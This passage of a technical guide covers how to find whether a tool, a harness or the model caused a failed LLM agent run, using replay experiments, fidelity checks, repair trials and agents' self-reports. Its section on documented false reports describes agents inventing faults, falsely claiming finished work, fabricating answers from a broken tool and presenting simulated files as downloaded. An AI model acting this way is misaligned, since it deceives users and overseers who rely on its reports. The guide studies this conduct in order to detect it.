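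- Position baseline. Naagarajan and Streif score three rules that always name the first, middle or last step. They choose the best rule on half of the runs, measure it on the other half, and subtract the result from the method's accuracy. The last-step rule gets 12% on the long Who&When runs, which leaves Opus 5 a lead of about 24 points. Even the lower end of its confidence interval, 21%, is above the rule.

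- Run length. Opus 5 did about 15 points better on the short Who&When runs than on the long ones. A single average would mostly reflect how many short runs the test contains. Accuracy by length is more useful, especially if a team's own agents run for hundreds of steps.

- Natural or injected errors. The Who&When failures are natural, so they contain no traces of injection, but their labels rest on the judgement of annotators. If a test uses injected errors, a reader should look for a separate score on natural ones, above all when the method trained on labels from the same pipeline.

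- Tolerance for several answers. The 35.7% counts only exact matches with one label, so it probably understates how often Opus 5 pointed to a step worth reading. Looser scoring needs its own baseline. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks which agents in a conversation were at fault, Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure with partial credit, against 50.0% for GPT-4.1. When the answer had to match the labelled set exactly, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

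## Re-running the failure with one part changed

Blaming a step for a failure means predicting that the run would probably have succeeded if that step had gone differently. An investigator can test this prediction with a replay, restoring the run to just before the step, changing one thing, and running it again from there. To find out whether the failure came from a tool or from the model, the investigator changes either the result the tool returned or what the model did with it.

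### The procedure

Take the sales run in which the query tool returned 100 of the 120 rows and the agent added them up without counting them. The tool was the origin of the failure, but the log doesn't show whether the agent could have caught it. A replay would go as follows:

1. Restore the database, the files, the conversation and the harness to the point where the tool had replied but the model had not yet read the reply.
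2. Continue from there 20 times without changing anything. These runs are the control.
3. Restore the same point, replace the 100 rows with all 120, and continue 20 times.
4. Restore it again, keep the 100 rows, add a sentence asking the agent to check that results are complete before using them, and continue 20 times.
5. Grade the 60 answers against $4.82 million.

The results below are invented, and the 95% intervals are approximate.

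| Continuation | Successes | Success rate (interval) | Gain over the control (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 2 of 20 | 10% (3% to 30%) | – |
| Tool result corrected | 15 of 20 | 75% (53% to 89%) | 65 points (35 to 81) |
| Faulty result kept, prompt to check | 12 of 20 | 60% (39% to 78%) | 50 points (21 to 70) |

Both gains are clearly above zero, but the 15-point difference between the two changes could be zero, since its interval runs from −13 to 40 points. Detecting a real difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 150 continuations of each kind.

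After the change, the agent has to continue the run live. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) replaces the evidence an agent has retrieved and then resumes the run. It notes that editing a finished transcript cannot show whether the agent would have passed the error on or recovered from it.

A prompt that mentions missing March rows would reveal the diagnosis, so the wording has to stay general. Any extra sentence might also change the agent's behaviour, so a careful control would include a neutral sentence of the same length. The investigator needs to patch the tool for the rest of the run, because if only one reply is corrected, an agent that queries again will get 100 rows again.

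The environment may need correcting too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against pairing a repaired history with an environment that the error has already damaged. If the agent had saved the wrong figure of $3.92 million to a shared report before the restore point, correcting the conversation would leave that figure in the report, so the investigator would have to restart from before the agent saved it.

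### Why the tool and the agent are both causes

In the invented results, the tool's short reply is a cause because the agent usually succeeds when only the reply changes. The agent's failure to check is also a cause because, given the same 100 rows, the agent usually succeeds when reminded to check. The failure needs both, so removing either one usually prevents it.

The gains can't be read as shares of the blame, because they add up to 115 points and the control left only 90 to gain. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, shows the same problem in a synthetic run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Changing one step at a time credited the two steps together with more than their total effect. Shah instead uses the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every combination of the other steps. This gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and a third,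 irrelevant step almost nothing.

For the sales run, this calculation needs a fourth set of continuations with both the full 120 rows and the prompt. Suppose 16 of 20 of those succeed. The corrected result adds 65 points on its own and 20 points on top of the prompt, an average of 42.5. The prompt adds 50 points on its own and 5 on top of the corrected result, an average of 27.5. The two averages add up to 70 points, the difference between the 10% success rate with neither change and the 80% rate with both.

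The label for this run would still list the tool as the origin. The entry for whether the agent could have noticed would change from "undetermined" to "yes", because one ordinary check revealed the error in more than half of the attempts. Fixing the tool helps every agent that calls it, while the prompt might protect this agent from other tools that drop rows. Five of the 20 continuations with correct data failed anyway, so this agent has other weaknesses that neither repair fixes.

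### Successes that the change did not cause

Without the control, an investigator can't tell a successful repair from a lucky attempt. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested this on 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. They logged every reply from the models and tools. To replay a run, they reused the logged replies up to a chosen step, then let the system continue live. The table gives the share of failures that each approach turned into successes.

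| Approach | Attempts | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start the whole task again | Up to 3 | 6.90 |
| Start again with criticism from a second agent | Up to 3 | 3.73 |
| Replay and intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31 |
| Replay and intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73 |
| Replay and intervene at a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.15 |

The last approach chose a step based on its symptoms and gave the agent an instruction matched to them. Luan and colleagues tested the choice of step and the instruction only together, so the gain could come from either. But the comparison with a random step shows that restarting midway is not enough by itself.

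Chance can also make a successful run fail when it is repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Some apparent repairs also left the original problem in place. One task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, and none of the web pages the system retrieved contained the data. After a plain restart, the system gave the accepted answer, 30%, and the grader passed it, although the system acknowledged relying on general historical patterns.

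Trying many corrections makes a lucky success more likely. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a model to generate several minimal corrections to a step, re-runs the rest of the trajectory with each, and counts the step as the cause of the failure if any re-run succeeds. If re-running without a correction succeeds 10% of the time, ten useless corrections have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of producing at least one success.

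*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores each replacement action against a paired placebo, so a model earns credit only if its replacement beats an ordinary continuation. It gave 13 leading models the same failures and asked each to choose an action to replace. Differences among the best models were no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Always replacing the last action did far worse than letting the models choose.

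### What four methods change

DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and ProbeAgent all run the agent again, but they change different things.

| Method | What it changes | Where the new run starts | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The coordinating agent's plan or instructions | A checkpoint in the failed run | The original failure |
| REFLECT | A repair message based on the diagnosis | The recorded conversation | Placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step |
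| Causal Agent Replay | The decision, tool result, history or model | The suspect step | The observed run |
| ProbeAgent | The task around the suspected trigger | The beginning of a new task | Other new tasks with the same trigger |

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides a failed run wherever the agents made a new plan. For each part, a model suggests which step was faulty and proposes an edit that should fix it. The system runs each edited version three times. The diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two runs succeed, and as refuted if at least two runs carry out the edit faithfully but get little closer to completing the task. If the agents don't carry out the edit, the test is inconclusive.

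| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Runs that succeeded (%) | Confirmed (%) | Partly confirmed (%) | Refuted (%) | Inconclusive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |

On a fourth set, made up of school mathematics problems, 49.0% of the edited runs succeeded. Ma and colleagues' main results don't include runs restarted from the same checkpoints without an edit, so some of these successes may be due to chance rather than the edits. Two other methods, in which the system criticized its final answer and tried to improve it, repaired none of the 26 failures in the part of Who&When drawn from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants.

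DoVer edits only messages between agents, so it can't directly test whether a tool result was at fault. Its inconclusive cases can still suggest a problem with a tool. In one, the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no way to scroll there in one step. Ma and colleagues added that ability and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer then solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

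*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the replay's outcome to improve the diagnosis. The method identifies a step as the likely fault, patches it and re-runs the agent. If the outcome flips from failure to success, it uses the contrast between the two runs as evidence for a second, refined diagnosis. On all four benchmarks tested, it located errors more accurately than the other methods that used the same model as auditor, with the largest gains on structured records of tool use.

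Causal Agent Replay is the most direct way to test whether the tool or the model caused a failure, because the investigator can replace the tool result in one set of runs and force a different action in another. The investigator can also edit the history, switch to another model, or change nothing and have the same model decide again. The last of these measures how much the outcome depended on one decision.

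When the agent decides a step again, it also decides every later step again, so a harmless step can appear to matter. In the sales run, redoing the harmless first step, in which the agent reads the table's description, would give it another chance to count the rows later. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where deciding again still makes a statistically clear difference. After that step, the run is bound to fail. Shah tested the method only on synthetic models with known causes, where it found the right step, so its accuracy on real failures is unknown.

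*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the agent on new tasks instead of restoring the failed run. For example, if an agent computed a total but never saved the report, ProbeAgent builds tasks that also require a saved file but use other data, tools or formats. It checks that these tasks are solvable and runs the same agent on them. If there are at least three tasks and the error recurs in at least two-thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's behaviour. If the error never recurs, ProbeAgent treats it as specific to the original task. Anything in between counts as weak evidence.

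Huang and colleagues applied this to 22 combinations of model and harness and collected 1,244 failures, which they condensed into 536 descriptions of recurring errors. Human annotators accepted 90.0% of the descriptions assigned to failures and rejected 83.3% of similar but wrong ones. Those figures measure how well the descriptions fit the failures, not whether the causes are right.

A task counts as a recurrence if the error appears in any attempt at it. With three attempts per task, an error that an agent makes 30% of the time would appear in about two-thirds of the tasks, and ProbeAgent would attribute it to the agent's behaviour about 73% of the time. This verdict therefore means the agent is prone to the error, even if it usually avoids it. If the new tasks share a faulty tool, ProbeAgent could also wrongly attribute the tool's fault to the agent.

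### Whether the restored run is the same run

A replay can mislead if the restored environment differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how often this happens in a November 2026 study that used simulated tools with random failures. They replaced the model with a fixed script that continued from 24 saved states, so any difference between the live run and the restored run had to come from the environment. Each restored copy had the same hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, as the saved state, but the restored run still diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

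The snapshot had left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Programs usually draw random numbers from a sequence that a starting number, the seed, fixes in advance. The live run had already used part of the sequence when Pakhomov and Nijkamp took the snapshot. The restored process had the right seed but started the sequence from the beginning, so the tool failures fell on different calls. After the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

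The common check of comparing restored copies with one another would have missed this problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed in all 24 states because all five had started from the same wrong position. Only a comparison with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning, exposed the error. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the script retried failed calls and ended with the same grade every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences from the live run would change what a language model does next.

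Suppose the original failure in the sales run involved a timeout on the March query. In the restored run, the timeout might hit a different call, and the agent might succeed for that reason alone. An unchanged control restored in the same way would also succeed, so the investigator would know not to credit the repair. But the experiment would no longer test the original failure.

Twenty continuations from the same exactly restored position will meet the same tool failures for as long as they make the same calls, so they show how the model varies but not how the tools do. To measure both, an investigator can use several seeds for the tool failures, with the same set for each version of the run. This also helps to separate the two sources of variation.

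Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that none of the replay methods they examined has a reported measurement of how often restored runs agree with the original runs. These methods include DoVer, REFLECT, Causal Agent Replay and the pipeline that planted errors for Who&When Pro.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested whether replaying real failed runs reproduced the original results. They took all 71 failed runs in an archive from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, and executed the recorded code again without a model. A replay passed if its printed output, database changes and test results matched the original in two separate attempts. With the benchmark's stated settings, 42 runs passed. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 passed.

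| What had to match | Stated settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 | 70 |
| Test results only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap came from login tokens whose printed expiry times differed, and ignoring the printed text nearly closes it. Ignoring it is reasonable when a fixed program does the replay, but a live agent reads that text and might react to a difference.

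The failures that passed under the stated settings were not typical. Only one of the 30 runs that logged in more than once passed, and none of the 20 runs that used several apps did, so a team that studied only the replayable failures would have missed every failure involving more than one app. With the generator reset, 18 of the 20 runs that used several apps passed.

A replay can pass every check and still be in a different state from the original run. One run with 20 logins passed under both settings. Every login produced the same token in the original and in the replay with the reset generator, but the 20 logins produced 20 different tokens in the replay under the stated settings. In each replay, Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out and tried to change a playlist with the first token. The change succeeded in the replay with 20 tokens and failed in the other, where logging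 out had cancelled the only token. An agent continuing from these two replays could have gotten different results from the same request.

### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a diagnosis is correct, fixing the named component should prevent the failure, ideally on tasks not used in the diagnosis. Making and testing the fix takes more work than replaying a single run, but it produces a repair the team can keep.

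*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harnesses with a system called HarnessFix, which links each step of a failed run to the code, prompt or tool description that shaped it. HarnessFix groups similar diagnoses, writes a patch limited to the suspect part, and keeps the patch only if it reduces the target fault without unacceptable damage elsewhere. Performance rose by 6.3% to 18.4% over the original harnesses on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld. These gains are good evidence that the patches were useful, but weaker evidence that any single diagnosis was correct, because a harness change can make up for a model's weakness. For example, a harness that counted rows and warned about short results would prevent the failure in the sales run, even though the harness did not cause it.

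In *Aegis* (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name), Song, Su and colleagues (2025) improved environments and left the models unchanged. After studying 142 failed runs, they made tools return more information and report changes of state, moved common calculations and rule checks from the agent into the environment, and bundled tool calls that usually follow one another. Success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average across GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, on tasks the researchers had not used to design the changes.

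Many of the failures they fixed were the agent's own mistakes. In one of their categories, agents ranked or compared tool results incorrectly, and the fix was to have the environment do the ranking. A successful repair to the environment therefore doesn't show that the environment was at fault.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested how well a diagnosis predicts the right repair. They ran four models on nine benchmarks in nearly 900,000 runs, varying the harness, the written skills (reusable instructions for a type of task) and the budget. They labelled the cause of each failure before looking at any repair results, and matched each type of failure to the remedy it suggested. The last column shows how many more points the matched remedy added than the average of the others.

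| Labelled cause | Matched remedy | Advantage in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in execution | Richer harness | 9.58 (4.77 to 13.93) |
| Missing capability, such as factual knowledge | Stronger model | 64.54 (58.68 to 70.16) |
| Errors in procedure | Written skill | 3.77 (−5.66 to 14.47) |

The diagnosis predicted the repair for execution and capability failures but not for procedural ones. Switching to a stronger model fixed more failures of every type than any other remedy, including execution errors, so a success after switching models is weak evidence of where the fault was. In 59.7% of comparisons, none of the remedies worked.

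These results depend on the labels. Jin and colleagues validated the labels with an independent judge, and an author checked a sample of 200. However, they excluded a set of mathematics questions because the judge could not reproduce the labels for them. The advantages for execution and capability failures remained after they allowed for estimated labelling errors.

Repairs worked best when the failure produced an error signal. In one comparison, the harness began to pass error messages back to a small model and allow retries. This kind of harness has nothing to pass back when a tool fails without an error message. On a set of reading questions, the change fixed 76.9% of the failures that had shown an error signal and 1.3% of those that had not. On spreadsheet tasks the difference was much smaller, 21.5% against 17.4%.

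*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the customer-service agent for Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. An inspection system finds conversations that went wrong, and an attribution stage separates the model's errors from defects in written procedures, tools or the harness. Defects go to the people responsible for those components, and only the model's errors are used for training. Over five rounds, the rate of bad cases for Meituan's own model fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The rate for GPT-5.4, which it was meant to replace, was 4.60%.

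That result supports the process as a whole, but it doesn't show how accurate the attribution was. A leading outside model does much of the attribution, and the reported comparisons that remove or replace parts of the system test how the model learns from corrections. To test the attribution, Jiang and colleagues would need to compare their system with one trained on every failure regardless of cause.

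### When replay is impossible

Live websites can change between the original run and the replay. In one run that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia's interface had answered normally the first time but rejected the request on replay because it had received too many. Logged replies solve this only up to the restore point. After that, the agent may request pages that it didn't visit in the original run, which the log won't contain. A team can avoid the problem by testing on a stored copy of the sites, if it made one before they changed.

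Other actions, such as sending an email or issuing a refund, can't be undone, and 20 continuations could issue 20 refunds. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones. The Keeta team has a simulation that tracks whether a refund or cancellation took place, which would make this kind of test safe. Without a simulation, an investigator can still replay the run up to the irreversible call, block the call, and count how often the agent tries to make it. This tests the agent's decision to make the call, but not what would have happened afterward.

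Re-running a failure is also harder when an outside company serves the model, because the same request can produce different replies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of four comparisons reproduced the original reply. A model on servers they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. Setting the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero doesn't remove the problem. When Luan and colleagues did so, three continuations of one run from the same history gave three different unsupported answers.

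Exact replay is then impossible, but an investigator can still compare success rates, as in the sales example. The changed and unchanged continuations should alternate over the same period. If the unchanged ones run on Monday and the changed ones on Friday, an update to the hosted model in between could look like an effect of the change.

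## Weighing the agent's own explanation

An agent often explains its failure in its final message, for example by saying that a tool was broken or that the tests were already failing. This explanation requires no extra runs, whereas a replay can take dozens. It may be true, an honest mistake or an invention, and a developer can usually tell which by checking the tool log. Developers may be inclined to believe the agent without checking because it made the choices that outside judges only read about.

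### Checking a claim against the log

*Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild*, a 2026 study of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, has a useful rule for telling a mistake from a fabrication. An agent can be mistaken only if it had something to misread, such as a partial output or an exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure). If the record contains no source for a claim, the study's rubric treats the claim as fabricated.

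The table applies this rule to the quarterly sales task and to a coding task.

| The agent's claim | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The database was down for March | A March query that returned a connection error | True |
| The tool cut the table short | 120 rows from the tool, 80 of them in the prompt | Mistake: the harness dropped the rows |
| The database was down for March | No March query | Invented |
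| The tests were already failing | A failed test run from before the agent's first edit | True |
| The tests were already failing | No test run before the first edit | Unsupported until somebody tests the original code |

The log has to come from the harness, because the agent's own summary of its calls is also being checked. If the agent says the tests were already failing before it changed anything, an investigator can restore the code from before its first edit and run the same tests several times, since some tests pass or fail at random. If they fail, the claim is true, though the agent was guessing if it never ran them on that code.

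A true report doesn't clear the agent, either, since its own query may have crashed the database.

### Documented false reports

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, documents where the model falls short of competent human researchers. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, Anthropic had Claude screen 886 sessions of everyday internal work and then sorted the problems by hand. Mythos 5 stated a guess as fact 41 times, falsely claimed to have finished or verified work 16 times, and invented details 3 times. Claude may have missed some problems during screening.

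In one published case, Mythos 5 invented a fault. While looking for bugs in a store of login credentials, it opened a session to investigate whether two credentials could share a name. It did nothing in that session, and the log contained no events, but it then reported that one customer's requests could authenticate with another customer's credentials.

Another case looks more like carelessness. While investigating a faulty software release, Mythos 5 blamed the release for an alert, repeating what a second agent had told it. The alert had gone off three and a half minutes before the release, so a glance at the timestamps would have ruled this out. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* lists similar failures by an earlier model, which claimed to be looking after pull requests (proposed code changes) when it wasn't.

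*Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* looked for agents that oversell, meaning they give the user a better picture of the work than the record supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe rating. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset.

Neither source separately counts false claims that a tool was broken. The overselling rubric would probably miss many of them, because falsely reporting an outage makes the situation look worse. A false claim that tests were already failing does fit the rubric's definition, because it makes the agent's work look better.

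The same study describes the reverse case, in which the agent hid a real tool fault. The user had started a planning session in which the agent was supposed to ask questions through a tool and record the answers. The tool was broken and returned an empty reply all 16 times. Instead of reporting the fault, the agent made up an answer each time, wrote the answers into a file of agreed decisions and saved it to the project. The user found out only because they could not remember being asked anything.

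*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports the same tendency in tests where a file or web address was unavailable. Agents simulated the result and answered confidently without mentioning the problem, and several models created a file themselves and presented it as the downloaded one. A developer who reads only the agents' explanations would therefore miss some real tool faults, as well as read about faults that never happened.

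### Whether agents excuse themselves

People tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, which psychologists call self-serving bias. If agents did the same, a developer should discount their claims that a tool failed and trust their admissions of faulty reasoning.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) report the result that looks most like such a bias. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs they presented the same claim as a user message, a calculator's result or a note in a memory block. They used only tasks on which the model had failed to correct the error unprompted. The table gives the percentage of 30 tasks in which the model explicitly rejected the claim.

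| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Tool result | User message | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0 | 3.3 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 26.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

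An outside role significantly raised explicit correction in 10 of 12 pairings of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. The tool role was less reliable, making a significant difference in 6 of the 11 pairings where the model had one.

A second copy of the claim inside the model's own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so repetition doesn't explain the effect. Instructions to distrust its earlier thoughts didn't help the model much, and two of the three did worse than the plain request for an audit.

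An agent with this habit would object to a wrong number from a tool but pass over the same number in its own reasoning, so its explanations would be biased towards blaming tools. The models often worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step, and their final answers barely changed between roles, so they weren't protecting a mistaken answer. Chen and colleagues argue that training gives models plenty of practice at rebutting others and little at singling out a line of their own reasoning. This seems to explain the results better than a motive to look good.

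A reverse test supports the same conclusion. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a planted wrong claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. In a small check, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, rejected the claim every time, whatever its role. The tasks were also short problems with checkable answers, and no model had to choose between blaming a tool and blaming itself.

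Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested for excuses more directly and at first seemed to find them. Six agents handled a simulated order in turn, from the raw-material certificate to the shop, and each filed a report that could name the step where a fault began. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps and divided the six steps among one, three or six companies. The table shows how often agents named the right step, in percent.

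| Agents' model | Companies | Fault at the agent's own company | Fault at another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3 | 13.4 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 6.1 | 37.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 42.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 18.5 | 63.8 |

These gaps disappeared once Arslan compared agents at the same distance from the defect. With six companies, the only agent whose own company is at fault is the one at the faulty step. It finds the defect in the material it receives, so it blames an earlier step. When a single company owned all six steps, there was no rival to blame, yet agents one step past the defect still named the right origin from 5.4% to 97.7% of the time, depending on where the defect was. Splitting the chain among three companies hardly changed the figures at matching positions (from 97.7% to 97.6%, 16.4% to 17.3%, and 5.4% to 1.6%).

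With the control, the experiment no longer provides evidence of loyalty to a company. It provides less evidence about whether agents make excuses for their own mistakes, because the software inserted the defects and no agent had made the error it was reporting on.

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, confronted models with their own errors. Six models matched three short handwritten answers to their writers' ages, learned the correct matches, and explained their choices. The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 explanations, three of them from DeepSeek V4. The task involved no tools, and the count came from a word search, which would have missed an excuse in unexpected words. In the condition with no extra framing, the models also had no errors to excuse in 83 of 219 sessions. Blaming the text would have been partly fair, since Lee had chosen answers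 that run against stereotype.

Confessions were also poor evidence. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model, and opened 108 of the 114 by thanking the user. It was also the least accurate of the six models without extra framing, and the most confident. An agent that apologizes readily when challenged may be agreeing with the user instead of reporting what happened.

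These results fit a tendency to report success and then accept whatever correction the user offers better than they fit a human-like self-serving bias. Agents do overlook errors in their own reasoning, but they also conceal tool failures that would have excused them, and they readily admit fault once someone points it out. A direct test would give agents failed runs with the same symptom, half caused by a tool and half by the agent, and count how often they wrongly blame the tool or themselves.

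### Asking every agent separately

In a system with several agents, a developer can collect an explanation from each one. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, had the agents that ran a task investigate what went wrong. A language model first lists every component that could have failed, including hardware and people. Each agent then writes an assessment of its own behaviour and the others', and votes privately. In the full version, the agents read one another's assessments and question each other before voting.

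The table gives the percentage of failures with a fully correct verdict. The agents and the single outside judge use the same model. The tests are 121 short runs from Who&When, a simulated rehabilitation clinic, and a simulated trading firm of 12 agents.

| Test | Model | Single judge | Private assessment, then vote | Vote after reading all assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6 | 55.4 | 57.9 |
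| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 | 47.9 | 49.6 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4 | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3 | 63.3 | 58.0 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0 | 46.7 | 44.7 |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7 | 30.7 | 32.0 |
| Trading firm | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9 | 85.3 | 36.3 |
| Trading firm | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3 | 83.3 | 34.3 |
| Trading firm | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2 | 66.7 | 53.9 |

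Private assessments beat the single judge in all nine comparisons, eight of them significantly. The method could also identify faulty equipment. When the clinic's walking robot reported false sensor data, the DeepSeek agents identified the robot in 1 of 10 runs if they voted directly from the log, and in all 10 if they wrote their assessments first.

Reading the other agents' assessments reduced accuracy most in the trading firm. One data feed had a conspicuous but harmless oddity, and most agents mentioned it. An agent voting alone usually named the real culprit. After reading the others' assessments, it also named the analyst who used that feed, and the analyst received at least as many votes as the culprit. Letting the agents question each other afterwards did not restore the lost accuracy.

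Private assessment's advantage over the judge may come partly from the scoring. The vote count keeps exactly as many suspects as there were real culprits, a number a developer wouldn't know, while the judge's list is scored as written. Private assessment also uses 5 to 23 times as many tokens as one judge. But the comparison between private and shared assessments doesn't depend on knowing the number of culprits, and it is a good reason to collect explanations before the agents read each other's.

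Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave extra weight to agents that blamed themselves. Equal weights would have produced the same verdict in every case, so the results don't support the extra weighting.

### What a useful self-report contains

A useful report lets someone check it without trusting the agent. For the sales run whose database connection failed, the report would include the exact March query, the time of the call, the full text of the connection error, and the result of each retry. It would also state that the agent did not look for a backup and that the $3.00 million figure covers only January and February. The agent's theory of the cause belongs in a separate field because readers tend to adopt it.

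Arslan measured how strongly an agent's own explanation influences a language model auditing its failure. The auditing model read reports from six agents and named the step where each fault began. Arslan then deleted the clause in each report that gave the agent's suspected origin of the fault, leaving the observations unchanged.

| Agents' model | Agents' suspicions | Auditor correct with the clause (%) | Without it (%) |
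|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | All wrong | 4.1 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | At least one right | 70.5 | 55.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | All wrong | 8.7 | 35.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | At least one right | 80.6 | 71.6 |

Stronger auditors had the same weakness. When the GPT-4.1 Mini agents were all wrong, deleting the clause raised Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 13.5% to 52.5%. The auditor also repeated false alarms. On orders with no defect, it blamed no one when the agents had raised no alarm, but it blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time when a GPT-4.1 Mini agent had raised a false one.

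Whether to hide the agents' theories from the auditor depends on how often the agents are right. With GPT-4.1 Mini, deleting the theories raises accuracy by 41.2 points when the agents are all wrong and lowers it by 14.7 when one is right, so deletion helps overall if the agents are all wrong in more than 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2) = 26% of cases. They were all wrong in 59.5%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the threshold is 25% and the agents were all wrong in 27% of cases, which explains why deletion left its overall accuracy almost unchanged. In a second simulation, of a software delivery chain, deletion did not clearly lower accuracy even when the agents were right. A team can measure how often its own agents are right on a sample of runs with known causes, or have the auditor commit to a verdict before it reads the agents' theories.

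Kraishan's fault-injection trials allow a rough estimate of how likely an agent's unchecked claim of a broken tool is to be right. Agents in the trials reported a problem about 3.4 times as often after an explicit tool error as when every tool worked (91.3% against 26.8%). If a third of a team's failed runs contain such an error, the odds are 1 to 2, and a claim of a broken tool raises them to 3.4 to 2, or a probability of 63%. For silent faults, where the ratio is 2.2, the same calculation gives 52%. The trials weren't limited to failed runs, so a team should replace these rates with its own.

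At 50% to 65%, an agent's claim is a good reason to check a particular line of the log, but not to excuse a run. The matching call and output can confirm that the tool failed, but confirming that the failure caused the wrong answer takes a replay, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue.

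## Keeping environment faults out of the training reward

If an evaluation counts a crashed server as the model's failure, somebody can correct the score later. In reinforcement learning, the same mistake changes the model, because a false zero (a failing reward that the environment or grader caused) penalizes whatever the model was doing at the time.

### How a group of runs becomes an update

In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail rewards, the model attempts a task several times, a grader gives each attempt 1 or 0, and the trainer adjusts the model so that what it did in the passing runs becomes more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each run with the other attempts at the same task. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, use it to train a mathematics model that writes and runs Python code. If rᵢ is the reward for run i,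 the run's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

A run's advantage applies to all the text the model generated in that run. A positive advantage makes the text more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the environment crashes at step 30 and the run scores 0, training also makes the 29 sound steps before the crash less likely.

In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the advantages for a group of n runs with k successes. Each success gets √((n − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(n − k)). If every run passes or every run fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

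### One crash in a group of eight

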